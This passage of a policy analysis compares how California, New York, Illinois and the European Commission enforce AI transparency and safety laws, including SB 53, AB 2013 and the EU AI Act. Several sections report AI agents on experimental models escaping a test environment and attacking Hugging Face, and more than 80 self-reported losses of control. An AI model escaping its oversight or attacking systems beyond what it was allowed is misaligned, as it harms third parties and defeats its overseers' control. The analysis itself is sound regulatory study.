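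The quality of the companies' reports would be a better measure. The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index could serve as a baseline, because it was published in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect. Repeating it with the same questions would show whether compulsory reports contain more than voluntary ones, although the index covers many subjects that the law does not. The state's own reports will be less useful for this purpose because they will contain only anonymised totals. From January 2027, OES and the Attorney General must each report annually on the incidents and employee disclosures they have reviewed.

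SB 53 faced a much bigger test than GPT-5.3-Codex in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, for about two and a half days. OES concluded that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for an incident report. The public documents that the law requires would not have covered the attack well either, because model reports are due only when a company makes a model available to others. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators whom OpenAI had admitted on restrictive terms. Mission Local reported that the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

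Attorney General Rob Bonta then used his general powers to open a formal investigation and, at the end of September, subpoena OpenAI, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The complaint cites OpenAI's own count of more than 80 occasions when agents escaped its control in tests. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were self-reported losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

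In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, with no separate claim under SB 53. Those two laws can apply directly to unsafe conduct, whereas under SB 53 Attorney General Bonta would have to find a missing document, a false statement or a failure to keep a commitment in a framework. He is asking the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, so an order to change its practices could matter far more to OpenAI.

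OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also said it had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The case offers some support for disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. SB 53 requires large developers to make more such statements in writing, and prosecutors can compare them with what investigators find.

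Such cases need staff. In February 2026 Bonta was building his office's expertise through a programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which relays a Reuters interview with him. The article gives no headcount or budget. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight of the office's lawyers besides Bonta, so the office can evidently staff one large case. Routine checks of every framework and model report would also need technical specialists, like those in the New York City consumer agency's new division. OES has at least hired one researcher who had worked on how to implement SB 53.

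### What California gave up

SB 53 is the second attempt at such a law. In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, also by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the risks it addressed were hypothetical. Newsom vetoed it that September.

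Newsom then asked a group of experts for a different approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed one based on "trust but verify". Lawmakers elsewhere had also become more cautious. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that several state bills after SB 1047 focused more on transparency and less on liability.

SB 53 began as the milder bill and then lost more of its enforcement provisions. To meet opponents' objections, its backers dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They made the assessments of internal use confidential instead of public. They also removed protection for contractors who report wrongdoing and the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Most of these changes made violations harder to detect or reduced the fine for them. *California's AI Safety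 Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

Anthropic supported SB 53, along with labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it. Accounts of OpenAI's position differ. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024, when the bill under debate was SB 1047.

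In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around internal controls. Both changes would impose duties to act, which SB 53 mostly lacks. The proposals that Engadget quotes do not include higher fines or outside audits.

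California also has a large financial interest in the companies it regulates. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That money helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. George Stigler would have expected the state to regulate such an industry gently, and the history of SB 53 mostly fits that expectation. The suit against OpenAI is evidence that California will still act against a company it depends on, at least after a scandal.

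### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on the state's attorney general to bring cases. Its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher fine is small for a company with revenue in the billions. The more important differences from California's law are that developers must register with the state, starting in November 2026, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

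A register reduces null compliance. An official can check whether each registered developer has published a framework, much as researchers check registered clinical trials for overdue results. A developer can still wrongly stay off the register, but failing to register is easier to prove than breaking a vaguely worded plan. The office also has the permanent job of watching a few companies, whereas California's Attorney General has to divide his attention among all the state's laws.

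Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to hire independent auditors, which California and New York left out. An auditor with access to internal records could catch a developer that publishes a good framework and ignores it, a violation that would not show up in a register.

A register would have made no difference in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, since everyone knew that the law covered OpenAI and that it had published a framework. An auditor could have established which safeguards were in place, but would still have had to decide what the disputed sentence required. Unclear wording is easier to fix when a company writes its framework than after it has released a model. An oversight office could ask a developer in advance what an unclear passage means and keep the answer on file.

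### Is disclosure the right place to start?

The best argument for SB 53 is that governments do not yet know enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose what they did. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A safety test written into law in 2024, for example, might now be one that every model passes.

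In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, employee tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law set a very low floor, since a company basically has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

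The two sides disagree less about disclosure than about who checks it. Singer and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, and they want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. As a description of the principle this is fair, but SB 53 itself contains much more trust than verification. It lost its audits, gives OES confidential summaries without a clear duty to test them, and leaves the rest to one official with many other responsibilities. (The report's contributors know the field from several sides. Since finishing their work on it, one has joined OES and another Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.)

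The argument that legislators know too little to prescribe safety measures also weakens with time. In 2025 they had little experience to draw on, which justified letting companies decide what their safety plans contain. But an outsider can check whether a company follows its own plan without an official theory of how to make AI safe, so California could have kept that audit even while the scientific questions remained unsettled.

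### The attempts to override state laws

Congress could still displace all three state laws by passing a federal law, which lawyers call preemption. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. Wiener called the administration's position "outrageous" because it opposed state laws while doing nothing at the federal level, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The order has not stopped California from enforcing its laws. Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation, and in September 2026 he joined attorneys general from both parties in asking Congress to regulate large AI developers.

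OpenAI has proposed a compromise it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A single national rule would save companies from filing three slightly different sets of documents and would protect people in states without such a law. Members of Congress are separately debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

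The effect of a federal law would depend largely on which enforcement provisions survived. A law that copied California's publication duties without New York's register or Illinois's audits would make the weakest of the three designs the national maximum. It might also move enforcement from state attorneys general to a federal agency with other priorities. If Congress preempted the states before New York's law had operated for a year or two, nobody would learn whether a register and a standing oversight office catch violations that California's Attorney General misses.

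## The European Commission as enforcer

The European Union has one set of rules for AI models in all its member states, and OpenAI would like Congress to do much the same for the United States. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those rules through its AI Office. The Commission gained most of its powers over AI companies only in August 2026, so it has a short record with them. Its case against the social network X, which it finished in 2025, better shows how it punishes secrecy. It brought that case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms.

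### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, about $140 million at the time, for breaching three transparency duties. This was its first finding that a company had broken the DSA, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026). X had turned its blue checkmark, which once showed that it had verified an account, into a paid feature. The Commission concluded that this deceived users and exposed them to impersonation scams. X's public archive of advertisements was opaque and unreliable, which kept researchers from examining the ads for possible threats. X also failed to give researchers access to public data from the platform.

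The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The case took almost two years, although much of the evidence was public, since anyone could buy a checkmark or search the archive. To prove that an AI developer had assessed a model's risks badly, the Commission would need to obtain internal records and take a position on unsettled science. Such a case could easily take longer, and the developer might have replaced the model before the case ended.

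The Commission based the fine on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches. The legal maximum was 6% of X's worldwide annual turnover, but Dagens' *Musk and X challenge record €120 million EU fine* points out that X does not publish its revenue. The fine was the maximum if X's turnover was €2 billion, and half the maximum if it was €4 billion. Dagens also compares the fine with the fortune of X's owner, Elon Musk, then roughly $490 billion. To judge deterrence, it would be more useful to compare the fine with what X earned from selling checkmarks, but that figure is not public either.

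X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, with Musk among the plaintiffs. According to TAG24's *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations*, the company complained of an "incomplete and superficial investigation" and of procedural errors that suggested "prosecutorial bias". The Commission said it would defend its decision.

On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X's appeal. This was the department's second intervention for one of Musk's companies in three months, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens. The Commission also had support from France, which had publicly backed the fine within days of the decision.

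EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), a statement by a network of digital rights groups, called the fine proof that the DSA could be enforced. The fine is good evidence that the Commission will punish a company with powerful friends, but weaker evidence that secrecy leaves a company worse off, because nearly two years passed before X was fined and the appeal could still overturn the decision.

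### From dialogue to a fine

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The duty to reduce risks goes beyond California's SB 53, which mostly requires a developer to follow its own plan.

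The extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. This works a little like New York's register, because a provider that has notified the Commission can hardly claim later that the rules do not cover it. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission must check a model's release date before accusing its provider of a breach.

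The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. The AI Office still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as a first tool of choice and says they will continue, with formal powers for when they are not enough.

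The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets it demand the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for any mistakes they make.

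*Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself if the documents are not enough to show whether the provider complies, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its panel of scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's procedural rules from July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow the AI Office to demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. The Office can also make the provider turn off any logging that would record the tests. Unlike the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, the Commission would not have to accept OpenAI's terms.

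*Article 93* lets the Commission tell a provider to fix its documentation or copyright policy, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so an AI Office without the staff or equipment to evaluate models would have trouble using that power. If a provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. SB 53 also makes developers keep their promises, but the Commission can reject a vague promise before it becomes binding.

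Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request, gives a false answer, refuses access to a model or ignores a corrective measure, but it must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to take its enforcement steps in order, so it can fine a provider for ignoring a request without first evaluating its model.

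The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. In the earlier example, skipping a safety test saved $3.8 million. A $600 million fine would outweigh that saving if the chance of incurring it were above about 0.6%. The Commission might never impose the maximum, but a fine a tenth as large would still outweigh the saving if the chance were above about 6%.

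Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the breach to act. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A company therefore gains little by stalling. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine, but it can also increase it, so an appeal is slightly risky.

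A case as slow as the one against X would do little to stop a model already causing serious damage. The July rules therefore let the Commission act before it opens proceedings. If a breach seems likely at first sight, it can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. A company might argue in court that procedural rules cannot create such a power, since Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to adopt only detailed arrangements and safeguards. The argument might fail, because Article 93 already allows the Commission to restrict a model.

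### Staff, experts and access

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team 38, about as many as the new technical division in New York City's consumer agency. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

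A report by the group Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The compliance and safety teams have 72 people, and would have 110 if they received all the new posts. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit group, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Seventy-two people could follow five or six developers fairly closely, but not several dozen.

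The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to Verdict. Besides advising, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, and its alerts can lead to an evaluation. The Commission may also appoint panel members to test a model. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in the previous year. This precaution is sensible but could rule out some of the best-qualified people, since AI developers pay for much of such testing.

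Until August 2026, even well-qualified evaluators could test a company's model only if the company invited them. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, its new cybersecurity model. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, which had prompted alarm about AI hacking, but they had not yet discussed access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said access would become mandatory in August where necessary.

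In September, the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, its evaluators will probably have to rely more on developers' systems.

Some violations will come to light only if someone reports them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. Employees can use a separate whistleblower tool. Business customers are better placed than the public to notice that a model's documentation is wrong, but a small company may hesitate to accuse a supplier its whole product depends on.

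### What a signature is worth

On 10 July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for these models, written by independent experts. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the duties the code explains are binding whether or not a provider signs.

The Commission promised less paperwork and more legal certainty to companies that signed and followed the code. Signatories can show compliance by following a method the AI Office already knows, while other companies must devise and defend their own. If a signatory breaks the law, the Commission must consider the company's commitments under the code when setting the fine. Article 101 does not guarantee a lower fine, and a company that signed the code but ignored it might not deserve one.

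Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta's refusal to sign the code was legal and did not exempt it from the Act. But it gives the AI Office more work, because officials must judge whether Meta's own approach is as good as the code. A company with Meta's legal department can probably handle the extra uncertainty, and may prefer it to making promises that the Commission could cite against it. The benefits of signing are likely to matter more to a company with fewer lawyers.

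xAI's choice fits the compliance formula. By signing, a company reduces the cost of working out how to comply, but it does not reduce the losses that follow from disclosure. Safety documents go mainly to the AI Office, whereas facts about training data can help copyright owners sue. xAI had also disclosed almost nothing about the resources behind its models in the 2025 transparency index. It may have had other reasons, and it must still obey the Act's copyright and transparency rules. But if companies can choose chapters, they will tend to leave out those that would cost them most.

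Signing the full code is not strong evidence of safe conduct either. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it before their models attacked other companies during tests in 2026. The Commission could ask whether they had followed the code's safety and security chapter, a more precise starting point than the Act's general duties.

### The requests of August 2026

The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, three weeks before the Commission's new powers began. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Within a month, the Office sent its first formal requests for information.

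Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, who writes as a representative of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because by 26 August a Commission spokesman had said that more than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia had been sent requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

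Companies had to reply, although the AI Office confusingly titled the document "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, simple requests are voluntary when they concern certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the developer of the underlying model. For models, Article 91 states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so, and the July procedural rules do not add a voluntary kind of request.

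Using the word "simple" in the title was still a mistake, because the Commission has to prove intention or negligence before it can fine anyone, and a company that ignored the request could argue that the word had misled it. Article 91 requires the request to warn about fines for incorrect or incomplete answers, but not about fines for not answering. The AI Office could avoid this argument by calling its next requests compulsory and mentioning both kinds of fine.

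The questions about safety and security covered four subjects, according to Mondaq and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*:

- how a company stops people or other AI systems from stealing its models
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators
- what it does about their safety recommendations
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

These subjects suit a first request because a company should have records about them. A developer that acted on an evaluator's recommendation can produce the recommendation and show what changed. A vague answer would suggest where the Commission should look next. The Commission could also ask the evaluators for their account, which would be harder for a developer to control than its own public report.

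The number of companies that received these questions is less clear. Arab 48 reports that the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' replies about safety and security. Mondaq gives the figure of more than 30 for requests about training-data summaries, which it treats as separate from the safety requests. The discrepancy may arise because, according to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received questions on top of the general ones. If so, the safety questions probably went to far fewer than 30 companies.

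The Commission did not name the recipients, but an October AWP headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, named OpenAI and Anthropic. Confidentiality should make the replies franker, but it also lets a company refuse to answer without public embarrassment, so the Commission has to rely almost entirely on the threat of a fine.

In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, and added that the Commission could restrict or recall a model. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies. It does not appear to have found any model provider in breach or fined one since then. It is too early to conclude that the requests have failed, given how long the case against X took.

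### Early fines or patient dialogue

In a letter shortly before the new powers began, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. American hospitals offer some support for this view, since even those whose maximum fine had not changed complied more in the year of the first fines. Google may be another example. The Commission fined it €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, and in September Google changed its search results to stop favouring its own services, though an order to comply may have mattered more than the fine.

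The argument for dialogue is that the companies know far more about their models than the Commission does. In a cooperative meeting, an engineer may mention a weakness that the Commission would not have thought to ask about. A company that expects a fine will send its lawyers and answer only what it must. The AI Office will also have to deal with the same few frontier developers for years. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative.

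But that year of cooperation had limited results. If Benifei is right, it did not give the EU early warning of the Hugging Face attack, and several meetings with Anthropic had not got as far as discussing access to Mythos. The Commission had no power to compel anyone at the time, so these cases are not a fair test of dialogue backed by fines. They do suggest that, without the threat of fines, a company will share roughly what it already wants to.

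Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid depends on both persuasion and credible punishment, so the Commission's choice of first target matters more than a general preference for one or the other. The best target would be a company that ignored a request for information or gave a false answer. The Commission needs little more than its letter and the deadline to prove that a company did not reply, whereas a company accused of poor risk assessment could dispute the science for years. A fine for silence would also do little harm to the dialogue with companies that answer. They might even welcome it, since they have already done the work of replying.

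American pressure makes both fines and dialogue harder. After the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission therefore has to consider that fining an American AI developer could bring retaliation against European industries unrelated to AI. A company that expects help from Washington also has less reason to make concessions in talks with the Commission.

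The pressure has not stopped the Commission from issuing fines so far. It fined Google about seven months after it fined X. Outsiders cannot tell whether the pressure has made its fines smaller or delayed other cases. The General Court's ruling on X could also affect AI cases. The DSA and the AI Act are separate laws, but if the court accepts X's complaints about procedure, AI developers will probably raise similar ones.

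The Commission has one good answer to the charge that it singles out American companies. It sent the August requests to companies on three continents, and it can apply the same deadline and penalty to a European or Chinese company that does not reply.

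## Summaries of training data

Some of the Commission's August requests concerned public summaries of training data, which many AI developers had avoided writing. California requires similar summaries. Developers have an unusually good reason to resist both requirements, because an honest account of their data can help an author, a newspaper or a privacy campaigner sue them.

### What the two laws require

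California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any system they have offered to the public since January 2022. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the twelve subjects the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether it bought or licensed them. Developers must also disclose whether the data include copyrighted work or personal information. The law does not specify how detailed the summary must be.

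That vagueness resulted from negotiations over the bill. An early version required "a description" of the data, according to Shen and colleagues. Industry groups objected that the duty was impractical and threatened trade secrets. Legislators then required only a high-level summary, let developers give ranges instead of exact numbers, and limited the law to generative AI.

The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary. That phrase is vague, but providers must use a template written by the AI Office. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form covering the model, its data sources and how the data is processed. It has separate entries for public datasets, private datasets, scraped web pages, users' data and synthetic (AI-generated) data. Providers must list the websites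 that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. They can disclose less about licensed data, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*.

| | California's AB 2013 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Developer's choice | AI Office template |
| Web sources | "Sources or owners" of the datasets | Websites that supplied the most data |
| Place of publication | Developer's website | Developer's website and every public distribution channel |
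| Enforcer | None named; probably the Attorney General | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $2,500 per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The $2,500 penalty comes from California's Unfair Competition Law, which Shen and colleagues expect the Attorney General to use because AB 2013 has no enforcement provisions of its own. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement equals 600,000 such penalties. Unless a court counts many violations, perhaps one for each user, a developer risks far more by disclosing information that helps a copyright plaintiff than by publishing nothing.

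Private citizens can sue under the same statute, but they have little to gain. A novelist would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose its data, which is harder than showing that it trained on her book. She could win restitution or a court order, but no penalty. She would usually do better to sue for copyright infringement.

### What companies have published

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted documents under AB 2013 by the time Shen and colleagues examined the first responses. OpenAI's short statement lists sources such as "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access". Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, and acknowledges in it that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright, trademark, or patent protection". Anthropic's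 document is the most detailed. In it, the company tries to address all the required subjects and describes some of its methods for acquiring and processing data.

All three companies had published documents, but Shen and colleagues found none specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. The law requires companies to say whether their datasets include copyrighted material, and saying that they "may" tells readers little. Even a plain yes would not have helped authors much. Copyright protects a work from the moment someone creates it, so almost any model trained on a large part of the web has learned from copyrighted material.

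The EU's duty to publish summaries of training data began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could fine anyone for ignoring it. That December, Open Future, which had proposed its own template for the summaries, complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models without proper summaries. An exhaustive search by Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. In March they reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the leading developers still had not published any. Small open-source teams had done so, including the Swiss AI Initiative, whose summary earned top marks.

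Preparing a summary therefore cannot be very expensive for a company like Google. Google's potential liability is a more plausible obstacle, though some open-source teams may have chosen data that nobody would sue over.

By 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its power to fine, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most leading developers had started publishing between March and August. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines mattered, because the duty had not changed.

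Later that month the AI Office sent its requests about training data to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq. Each had to supply a summary and explain how it complied with EU copyright law. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker, listed 80 summaries. In August the lab had found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. The December list also included summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, but none from Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi or Huawei.

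The Commission's requests may have prompted some of these publications, especially since Borak reported that companies in Asia received requests. But the Commission had not named the companies it asked for summaries, so outsiders cannot compare them with those it did not ask. New models also kept coming out, and each needed a summary. Part of the increase came from Microsoft's older Phi models, which account for nine of the 16 summaries that the lab had not yet graded.

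The lab also counted 46 models without a summary in December, but that figure is preliminary. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI may not have to publish a second summary, unless the two differ significantly. Anthropic's six missing summaries are all for versions 4.1 to 4.6 of Claude, while the later versions on the lab's lists have one. Anthropic seems to have started publishing summaries as enforcement approached, without adding them for the earlier versions.

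### What the summaries leave out

Blankvoort and colleagues grade summaries on 242 measures. The measures cover transparency, such as whether the information is clear and complete, and usefulness, such as whether the intended readers can find and understand it. In December, the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Claude Opus 5's had a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4's had a D+ for both. One summary from the French developer Pleias had an A+ for both.

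The omissions that the lab described in August could reduce providers' legal risk. No provider named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Most acknowledged using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not identify the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found no information about scraped websites in Anthropic's summary.

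Companies could reasonably call their choice of websites a trade secret. That defence is weaker for the version of Common Crawl they used, because a competitor would learn fairly little from it, while a publisher could use it to check whether its articles were in the archive.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI went to court instead of relying on vague wording. On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, it sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company makes three constitutional arguments, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. It claims that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets, and is too vague to follow.

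Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI needed to show that the specific information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the claim too abstract. But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", a phrase that MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes. xAI appealed, and the federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November. By 28 November it had not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

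xAI's trade-secret argument depends on how much detail California requires. xAI can comply without revealing anything valuable if a few sentences like OpenAI's are enough, but its claim becomes stronger if the state insists on details that an author could use. xAI has also published EU summaries for two Grok models, and the Dublin lab rates those summaries as slightly more useful than OpenAI's. This makes it harder to believe that any summary would destroy xAI's business, although AB 2013 covers some subjects that the EU summaries don't, such as when a developer first used each dataset.

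The free-speech argument could affect many more laws. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the test that favours speakers most. The trial judge used an intermediate test, which required California to have a valid interest in the information. California is asking for the more lenient rational-basis test. Transformer reports that if xAI won under strict scrutiny, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Even the intermediate test would give companies better grounds to sue.

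California says the information in training data summaries helps people choose what to buy. xAI replied in the trial court that consumers do not care about training data. The first summaries weaken California's argument because they give shoppers almost nothing to compare.

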